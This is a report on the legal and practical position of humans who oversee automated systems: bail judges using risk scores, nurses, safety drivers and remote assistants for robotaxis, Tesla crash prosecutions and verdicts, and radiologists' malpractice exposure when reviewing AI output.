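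Frakes and Gruber studied medicine without AI, but other overseers have similar options. A safety driver can brake whenever the car hesitates, and a content moderator can remove anything doubtful or send it to someone more senior. If the machine is usually right, such caution can make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examined bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. These results are evidence of the harm needless overrides can do, but the researchers did not test why the judges overrode the algorithm, so the results don't show whether fear of blame was a cause.

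Accountability could plausibly lead overseers to reject good advice from an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla reason in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must answer for a decision examine advice more critically, and that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's. An overseer who expects to justify a decision might then reject a system that is right 95% of the time because it is wrong the other 5%.

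Some defensive work is only documentation. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some radiologists who disagree with an AI finding now add a statement to the patient's record explaining why. This slows them down and, according to Parikh and Lexa, causes resentment. Having to write an explanation might occasionally make a radiologist reconsider, but it also gives tired radiologists a reason to agree with the AI, because then they don't have to write anything.

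### Agreeing with the machine

Overriding the machine protects an overseer only when the override is easier to defend than agreement, and often it isn't. The best field evidence comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which studied how Kentucky judges set bail between 2011 and 2013. The state scored each defendant's risk from 0 to 24 using questions such as whether the person had missed court before. Judges learned whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state kept the same scoring but began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money.

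The recommendation had a large effect even though it was based on a risk level judges already had, which suggests they cared about more than the information. Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, who received the recommendation, with those just above it, who did not, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 40% for the first group relative to the second. The new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably been ignoring. After adjusting for this, Albright attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation alone.

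Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake. Nobody can see the mistake of jailing a harmless defendant, because someone in jail has no chance to prove they are harmless. This pushes judges towards harsher decisions. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the change some of the blame for a lenient decision could go to the legislature that had recommended it.

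The liability here is mostly political and professional, since American judges are generally immune from damages for their rulings. Albright's results fit the explanation based on blame, but the study measured only decisions, so it can't rule out other explanations. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set policy, or because it gave them a default when they were busy.

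In Kentucky, this deference kept people out of jail who were probably safe to release, as the law intended. Deference is much more dangerous when the overseer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because fear of blame would make the overseer least likely to object in the few cases where an objection is needed.

Doctors have some reason to think that agreeing with an AI is legally safer. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI than for rejecting it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to countries where court-appointed experts decide.

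Doctors worry about personal liability. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists were uneasy about software that flags a patient as a suicide risk when their own conversation with the patient suggests otherwise. One asked how a doctor would defend that decision in court. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, though breast imagers feared lawsuits long before AI. Neither source measured whether this worry changes how doctors work, for example by leading them to order more tests or follow the software more often.

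### Silence about errors

Near misses can help a company learn that an oversight job is badly designed before anyone dies. If ten safety drivers report that they looked away and only just braked in time, the company can change the job. But drivers will report this only if they expect to keep their jobs. After Uber fired Adam Caplinger, who had reported his own phone use, his colleagues could reasonably have concluded that it was better to say nothing.

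Aviation deals with this through "just culture". European Union law defines it as a culture that does not punish frontline staff for actions or decisions in line with their experience and training, but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". In the United States, pilots can send reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and NASA removes the names. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way.

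Neither arrangement gives controllers or pilots much protection after a disaster. The American protection excludes accidents and crimes, and the European rules leave national criminal law intact, so prosecutors can still charge them when people die. Just culture protects people who report the small failures that come before an accident.

Denmark's experience suggests that this protection can work. In 2001 the country changed its law to let aviation staff report incidents confidentially and without punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (GAIN, 2004), by an international aviation safety network, reports that Denmark's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The legal change can't explain the whole increase, because the service also introduced a new reporting system and encouraged staff to report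 more kinds of event. But controllers had evidently been leaving many incidents unreported.

Hospitals have tried to copy this approach, and many nurses saw the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught as a betrayal of it. In December 2017 Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to fetch Versed, a sedative, from an automated drug cabinet for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. She typed "VE", but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught used an override, which lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist reviews the order, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and gave Murphey the drug. Murphey stopped breathing and later died.

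Vaught admitted the mistake at once. The hospital fired her, settled with the family and failed to report the error to regulators, as it should have. Federal inspectors learned of it the following autumn from an anonymous tip. Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019 but never charged the hospital, although an investigator testified at the trial that it bore a heavy burden of responsibility. Vaught said that nurses used overrides every day because of problems with the cabinets, but prosecutors replied that the hospital had fixed these problems before Murphey's death. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years of supervised probation.

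Vaught had more control than most people in a moral crumple zone, because she could have read the label. But the hospital decided how easily nurses could override the drug cabinet and which drugs they could get that way. Nurses who override a cabinet several times a shift stop treating its warnings as unusual.

The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from reporting errors. The prediction is reasonable, since much of the evidence against Vaught came from her own honest account, but it does not show that reporting fell. The effect would be hard to measure because a drop in reports after March 2022 could mean that nurses were hiding mistakes or making fewer of them, and hospitals were changing in many other ways as the pandemic eased. Researchers could compare reported errors with errors that pharmacists or auditors find independently. If reported errors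 fell while independently found errors stayed level, nurses were probably staying silent about mistakes.

The case changed the law in Kentucky, which in 2024 gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm caused by their care, except for gross negligence and intentional or similarly serious misconduct. Such a law might not have protected Vaught, because the jury could convict her only if it found a gross deviation from ordinary care. The immunity can reassure nurses only if they can predict which mistakes prosecutors will treat as gross negligence.

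### Refusing the job

Those who argue that liability drives people away from oversight jobs most often cite the conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer. In 2016 two hackers stole data on about 57 million of Uber's users and drivers. Sullivan's team paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for people who report security flaws, and had them sign an agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan did not tell it about the new one.

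In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years of probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting that its staff had hidden the breach and by agreeing to cooperate with prosecutors.

Security officers took the case as a warning about their own legal risk. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 of them by Proofpoint, a company that sells security software, about two-thirds said they worried about personal liability. Roughly seven in ten said they would not join a firm without liability insurance for its senior staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 lawsuit against the security chief of the software company SolarWinds may also have contributed to these concerns.

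These answers describe intentions, and they suggest hard bargaining more than mass departures. Safety drivers and content moderators seldom have that bargaining power. Sullivan's position was also very different from theirs, because he was an executive and the jury convicted him of hiding a breach, not of failing to prevent one. Unlike Vaught's case, which gives nurses a reason to hide problems, his gives security officers a reason to disclose them.

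Economists disagree about how much liability affects the supply of doctors, but the effect looks small. *Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services* (Kessler, Sage and Becker, 2005) found that American states which directly limited malpractice awards had 3.3% more doctors three years later than they would otherwise have had. *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2015) found no measurable increase after Texas limited awards in 2003. Doctors have put a decade into their careers, so they are unlikely to leave over a modest change in risk. Someone who could earn the same driving a delivery van might be quicker to refuse a job as a safety driver, but only if they knew about the risk before they started.

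### The case for keeping some personal liability

Abolishing personal liability would also have drawbacks. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied states that capped malpractice damages and found that preventable harm to hospital patients rose afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with Frakes and Gruber, who found no harm from immunity, but the two studies covered different patients and measured different outcomes. Damage caps also reduce the pressure on hospitals, which may then spend less on safety, so the rise may reflect weaker incentives for hospitals more than carelessness among doctors.

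The case for keeping liability is stronger for deliberate choices than for lapses of attention. The threat of liability should deter deliberate choices more effectively, because the person has a moment to think about the consequences. Employers can also discourage such choices, but some would rather not check for them, and an overseer who ignores the job entirely endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

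Firing overseers or revoking their licences may be enough in most of these cases. Either penalty can follow a dangerous choice that hurt nobody, whereas a homicide charge requires a death. If Uber had reviewed Vasquez's footage from earlier nights when nothing went wrong, it could have taken her off the road before the crash that killed Herzberg.

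## Safety drivers, vehicle monitors and remote operators since Tempe

Uber paid Vasquez to sit in the car and watch the road. Waymo and Tesla now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and the people who assist those cars are in offices, some in the Philippines. Most of these remote workers can't steer or brake, but they can contribute to an accident, usually by giving the software a wrong answer. That leaves investigators with different evidence from a video of someone looking at a phone.

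### Monitors inside and behind the car

Tesla has put its overseers in several positions in little more than a year. When it launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat. Its ride-hailing cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had safety drivers behind the wheel (InsideEVs, 2026). The difference probably reflects state rules, since California requires a separate permit to run cars without a driver and Texas did not at the time.

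In January 2026 Tesla began offering Austin rides with no employee in the car, but The Drive (2026) reported that monitors were following the robotaxis in separate cars. By September the Austin cars had no monitors on board, and about 30 more driverless Teslas were running in Dallas and Houston, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

A monitor in the passenger seat can grab the wheel, but one in a following car is probably too far away to prevent a collision that develops within a few seconds. Moving the monitors to following cars also saved no labour, so Tesla probably did it to test the software gradually and to advertise an empty car. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Tesla moved them because a monitor might face prosecution.

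Federal rules set no minimum crew for a test car and no limit on the crew's hours, so companies that keep people in their test cars have a lot of freedom over how to staff them. After Tempe, Uber returned to two-person crews and shortened their shifts, but its competitors had no general duty to do the same.

### What remote assistants can do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares Aurora's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The other companies also described their remote staff mainly as advisers, though Tesla's can drive the car in some circumstances. The table summarises the seven replies.

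| Company | Where remote staff work, and for whom | Can they drive the car? | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania; its own employees | No | 12-hour shifts, three or four days at a time |
| May Mobility | Michigan; its own employees | No | 7¾ hours excluding lunch, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada; employer not stated | No | Not stated |
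| Nuro | United States; employer not stated | No | Not stated |
| Tesla | Texas and California; its own employees | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | About 7½ hours at the desk, for at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines; outside suppliers help to supervise the overseas staff | No, apart from one emergency tool | Typically nine-hour shifts |
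| Zoox | United States; employer not stated | No | Regular breaks; hours not stated |

A Waymo car requests help when it meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction. It sends a question to the next available agent with the right certification, who answers it or suggests a path and then becomes available to other cars. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo told Markey that agents answer within seconds on average, and that the software resolves most of its questions before an agent replies.

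Waymo's emergency tool lets a specially trained agent in the United States move a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control. If everything else fails, they can take over a stationary car and drive it out of a bad position, though the car limits their speed and acceleration.

Connection delay matters much more when someone is driving the car remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels more than four feet in that time. Tesla did not disclose its delay. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, which probably matters less when an operator is advising a stopped car about a traffic cone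 than when an operator is steering.

These jobs partly avoid the problem that Parasuraman and colleagues measured, because an agent who answers questions all day is not waiting hours for a single failure. Automation bias could still affect these agents, especially if the software proposes an answer and they only have to approve it. May Mobility's and Motional's agents approve driving plans that the car proposes.

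### How many cars one person covers

No company gave Markey its ratio of cars to remote staff, and Waymo withheld its own as confidential. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which gives a rough estimate of 43 cars per agent. It also reported more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 rides for each hour that an agent works.

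How heavy that workload is depends on how often the cars send requests for help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. If each request takes 30 seconds, an agent handling 34 rides an hour would be busy for 17 minutes of that hour at one request per ride. At four requests per ride, the work would take 68 minutes, so the agent would have to hurry or leave cars waiting. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had substantially reduced requests per mile and that its staffing would change accordingly.

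By the end of November, the fleet had since grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan to more than quadruple that number. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty around the clock, so Waymo has a strong financial reason to have each agent cover more cars.

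Regulators can set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. The reasons for the rule included fears about taxi drivers' jobs as well as safety, so the old ratio does not measure how many operators the cars needed.

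### A wrong answer in Austin

One incident shows how blame might reach a remote agent. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

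If the car had hit a child, a prosecutor would have had a record of the agent answering a simple question wrongly. That record would look worse for the agent than for Waymo, even though the software had stopped correctly and then followed bad advice that Waymo had assured Markey the software could reject. Waymo also chose the wording of the question and what the agent could see. It judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and in Skitka's experiments, people who had to justify their speed did not make fewer errors.

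Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence. Waymo's Philippine staff need only a local one, but this agent worked in Michigan, so the lack of an American licence seems unlikely to explain the mistake. Moving all the jobs to the United States would not by itself have prevented it.

The official response has focused on Waymo. The company and the school district are the only parties to the investigation by the NTSB, which has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, began examining similar incidents in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December to update their software, before the January incident. Waymo's general policy is to decertify agents immediately after a mistake and retrain them before they return to live work, so this agent probably faced some consequence, but a much milder one than a criminal charge.

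### How attention monitoring works

A camera in the car films the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the head and eyes in each frame, estimates where the driver is looking, and sounds an alarm if they look away from the road for too long. A company can also have the system send a clip to a supervisor, who judges whether the driver was checking a mirror or reading a phone. If the company keeps the clip, investigators can use it after a later crash.

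With a three-second limit on looking away from the road, a car going 40 mph travels 176 feet before the alarm sounds. A one-second limit would catch more lapses but would also set off the alarm during ordinary glances, and people learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the Tempe crash, so an alarm that sounded after three seconds of looking away would have gone off about three seconds before impact. That might have given her barely enough time to brake. The alarm would have been more useful earlier that evening, when she looked down for much longer. A supervisor who saw video of this right away could have ended her shift.

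Even a perfect camera measures only where a safety driver is looking, not what the driver notices. A driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else, so a clean record does not prove that the driver was ready to take over.

Remote centres can prevent many distractions more simply. Aurora limits personal devices in its work area, and Waymo bans them from its operations floor. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks web browsing and video streaming on its agents' computers. Its managers watch agents during live shifts, and the company records the agents' screens. Tesla told Markey that its software detects inattentive remote staff, but did not explain how. It also said that its supervisors check a selection of sessions every week.

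Monitoring is more likely to prevent accidents if staff can admit to a problem before the software or a supervisor finds it. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue, and May Mobility treats its fatigue measures as non-disciplinary. Tesla lets staff stop work if they report fatigue, but it also warns that it may fire them for working while drowsy. Denmark's experience with air traffic controllers suggests that Aurora's approach would lead to more reports, though a company can have such a policy and still treat staff badly for using it.

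### When a recording protects the operator

Suppose a remote operator moving a car at 8 mph hits a cyclist, and a camera on the operator's face records a glance at a phone just before the impact. The glance made no difference if the cyclist appeared on the operator's screen too late for the operator to stop the car, perhaps because the video lagged or another vehicle blocked the view. Without a recording of the screen to show this, the case would look easy for a prosecutor.

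The same screen recording could also show the cyclist clearly visible for four seconds, which would make the case against the operator much stronger. A fair investigation therefore needs the recording of the operator's screen, the connection delay and the time of each command, along with any video of the operator. A company that stored only the face camera's footage would lose much of the evidence that could clear its employee, while keeping what is most likely to incriminate them.

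Companies also decide how much of the record the public sees. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in October 2025 in which Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance switched on. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. In both reports to the federal regulator, Tesla blacked out the software version and its account of the crash as confidential business information. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they don't request confidential treatment for their crash narratives.

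### The manslaughter charge in Texas

Ordinary drivers who use driver assistance do a job similar to a safety driver's, but without training, pay or a supervisor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver remains fully responsible for driving. No employer limits how long the driver can use it or follows up after a near miss. But the driver chooses when to switch it on and can override it at any time.

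On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (Reuters, 2026) cites an arrest affidavit in which he said he was making a delivery for DoorDash, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". The car reached 73 mph, and nobody touched the brake in the minute before the crash.

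Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July. Two weeks later, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported that Butler had switched the system on, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down on a street with a 30 mph limit. Covering Katy pointed out that the report corroborated data Tesla had released four days after the crash.

Tesla released this data, but its reports on the two freeway crashes were blacked out. The contrast shows how a company can publish data quickly when it suggests the driver caused a crash and withhold details when the cause is less clear. It is not evidence that Tesla misled anyone about Butler, because the company's account of the Katy crash was accurate on the main point.

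Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, not just criminal negligence. Investigators found searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" on Butler's phone, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, which might suggest a reason for overriding the system. But the pedal data can't show why his foot was on the accelerator. If he suddenly lost consciousness with his foot pressing down, he would still have overridden the system, but probably not recklessly, unless he had reason to expect losing consciousness.

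The Next Web's summary went further than the evidence in saying that, according to the NTSB, the driver caused the crash. The NTSB's report was preliminary and did not determine a probable cause. Its findings still make the case a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because Butler's car sped up when he pressed the accelerator, whereas Vasquez failed to correct a machine's mistake.

### A jury divides the fault in Benavides

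In 2019 a driver named McGee was using Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system, in a Model S in Florida. He dropped his phone, reached for it and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. According to a summary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued at the 2025 trial that Tesla had encouraged inattention by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, and that the system was defective because it failed to recognise the parked vehicle and brake.

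Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". A company arguing that the driver was fully responsible would struggle to explain that earlier statement to a jury.

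The jury found that both McGee's negligence and a defect in Autopilot caused the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee but still awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal. Tesla also owes $43 million in compensatory damages for its share of the victims' loss.

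If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share, the full loss was about $130 million. With the punitive damages, Tesla would pay $243 million, nearly twice the loss, even though the jury put most of the fault on the driver. In the robot company's calculation, a share that large would justify a second operator many times over. But few crashes lead to a verdict like this one. If Tesla paid this much in only one of every four comparable crashes and nothing in the others, it would pay less than half of the loss on average.

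This was also a civil trial in which experienced lawyers represented both sides and the jury heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and advertised the product, whereas Avery's survey participants read a short crash report. The jury gave McGee a smaller share of the fault than those participants typically gave drivers, but a single lawsuit that the plaintiffs thought worth taking to trial can't show what most juries would do.

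The verdict is not final. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set it aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages assigned to Tesla. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million, still more than the victims' full loss.

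### Why companies redesigned these jobs

The clearest evidence of what shapes the design of oversight comes from permits and other regulatory approvals. Nuro told Markey that California's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. Zoox said it trains its staff to meet a specific California regulation, and that the federal exemption for its unusual vehicles also comes with training and reporting requirements. Waymo (2026) asked California's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan in connection with its expansion to more of the state. These companies had to satisfy a regulator before they could run or expand their services, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

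NHTSA has also changed the job of ordinary Tesla drivers. After the agency's long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The recall came more than a year and a half before the Benavides verdict, so the verdict can't have caused it, though the threat of lawsuits might have contributed.

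Cost is probably why Waymo made the largest change, removing people from the cars. With a driver in each car, it would need thousands of drivers on every shift, compared with about 70 remote agents at the beginning of 2026. Cost may also explain why about half of those agents work in the Philippines, although Waymo says the reason is to support a service that operates worldwide at all hours. Markey has responded by asking NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Political pressure could therefore affect where these jobs go next.

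The influence of verdicts is harder to see. In Benavides, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the award would create a duty to adopt features not yet standard in cars. Its members evidently expect such verdicts to affect design if courts uphold them. But Tesla could respond by changing its warnings, its automatic braking or just its advertising, and while the appeal continues it may avoid anything that looks like an admission.

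There is little evidence that companies redesigned these jobs because an overseer might go to prison. None of the seven replies to Markey mentions this risk. The omission is weak evidence, because Markey did not ask about the risk and a company would gain nothing by admitting that it kept logs to use against its staff. Uber had also banned phones before Tempe, so the idea behind the phone bans at remote centres did not come from the case. Companies can now enforce the bans much more easily because everyone works in one room.

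Companies have a good technical reason for the rule that remote staff may only advise, since a car that can drive itself to safety does not depend on a fast connection. But the rule could owe more to liability, because it also supports the argument that the worker is not the driver. Waymo hired the testing firm TÜV SÜD to audit its remote programme in 2025, and the auditors checked, among other things, whether its agents' work counted as assistance or driving. Treating their work as assistance may protect agents from the charges that a safety driver could face. It also makes it harder for Waymo to blame them, because the company has told a senator that its software makes every driving decision.

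### Crashes with nobody in the seat

In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had no part in the driving before the crash, so the police had no lapse of attention to find. In Tempe, by contrast, the police had a warrant for Vasquez's phones by the following evening.

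When there is no driver to investigate, attention quickly moves to the company. On 17 November 2026, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after problems in construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame a car or its maker more when the car drives alone.

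A company could still involve a human by programming its cars to request a remote agent's approval before any risky manoeuvre. It would then have a record that a person had approved the manoeuvre, even if the agent had little time or information. Tschider's idea of the overseer as a liability shield would apply to such an agent almost as well as to a safety driver. If the agent was an employee, vicarious liability would weaken that protection in a civil suit.

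If the software makes a fatal mistake without requesting human input, prosecutors may have no frontline worker to charge, and under a law like Arizona's they would still struggle to convict the company. A death like Herzberg's could then lead to a settlement, a recall and a suspended permit, but no conviction.

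## Clinicians who review AI output

When a hospital's AI contributes to an injury, a doctor is almost always named on the report, whereas a driverless car can crash with no one for the police to question. Malpractice law focuses on the doctor, and courts mostly treat AI as one of the doctor's tools.

### How malpractice law reaches the doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured them as a result. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* defines the standard as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. In an American trial, each side hires medical experts to argue about what that practitioner would have done.

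This test includes no separate question about who chose the software or whether the radiologist could tell how it worked. If the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist dismissed, the patient's lawyer can ask why a competent radiologist would ignore the warning. If both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the lawyer can argue that the radiologist was there to catch the AI's mistakes.

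A patient who sues a doctor for relying on AI output can still lose. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that a tool may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others. That makes it hard to prove that the doctor should have distrusted the output for a particular patient.

Other countries also place liability first on the doctor. According to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, Japan's health ministry declared in 2018 that AI is a "tool" and that the physician bears final responsibility for the diagnosis. In the European Union, doctors do not have to guarantee their equipment against technical faults, but they are liable for their own lack of care. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* adds that the profession has not yet developed a standard of care for using AI, so doctors there can't look up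 what a court will expect.

### What stands between the patient and the software maker

Developers are usually richer than doctors, but patients who sue a developer face several obstacles they wouldn't face in suing a doctor. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including some decisions outside medicine.

Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. When they do apply it, most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. The patient has to identify the flaw that produced the wrong output, not just show that the output was wrong. This is expensive when the flaw lies in a model that even its developer finds hard to interpret.

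Federal law can also block some state injury claims over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed. This protection mainly covers devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review, and most diagnostic AI has not gone through it.

Another obstacle is the "learned intermediary" doctrine in drug law, under which a manufacturer fulfills its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that the doctrine may also protect an AI developer when a doctor stands between the software and the patient. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* objects that the doctrine assumes the doctor can evaluate the risk. When a language model produces convincing but false evidence for a diagnosis, a busy doctor is less able than the developer to notice. The objection seems right to the extent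 that the doctor has no practical way to check the output, but it is weaker when the output describes a scan the doctor can examine.

The case lawyers cite most often is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart screening in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his measurements to HeartWise, a company in Texas, whose software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". It labelled his heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report but testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images. Sampson's mother recalled a nurse practitioner telling him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. He died of a different congenital heart condition less than three weeks later.

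The court threw out the negligence claim against HeartWise. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the ruling to the company's licence, which left final medical decisions to the doctors. The licence was only part of the reason, because the family had never alleged that the program was badly designed, according to the opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* on Justia. The family's own expert testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it on a man of 29.

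The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had promoted its tests. A licence that leaves diagnosis to doctors may therefore offer a company little protection if it promises patients a diagnosis in its brochures.

The negligence claims against the doctors also went back to the lower court, but for a procedural reason, which was that the doctors had never asked that court to dismiss them. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a doctor must double-check a "normal" result from software.

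Patients' lawsuits fare better when they can point to a particular flaw. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, which Mello and Guha also discuss, the court upheld a claim that a confusing interface had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. A confusing interface is much easier to show a jury than an error inside a neural network.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

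Most malpractice suits settle, and the rest can take years, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues asked 652 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Another 682 judged a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer that killed the patient.

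The researchers divided each set of participants into five groups, which read different accounts of the AI's role. One group was also told that the AI had a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that one in every 100 scans it clears has the abnormality. Another was told that it had a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of the scans it flags are false alarms. The table uses figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* to show the share of participants who sided with the patient.

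| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the problem, the share siding with the patient rose by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI had missed it too, this did not reliably protect the radiologist. Having the software could therefore hurt a radiologist's defense in a lawsuit without helping it much.

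Bernstein said people may believe AI is "magic" and gets everything right (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). Part of the penalty may be fair, though. A radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning has arguably been less careful than one who had no warning, just as a driver who ignores an alarm is more at fault than one whose car has no alarm.

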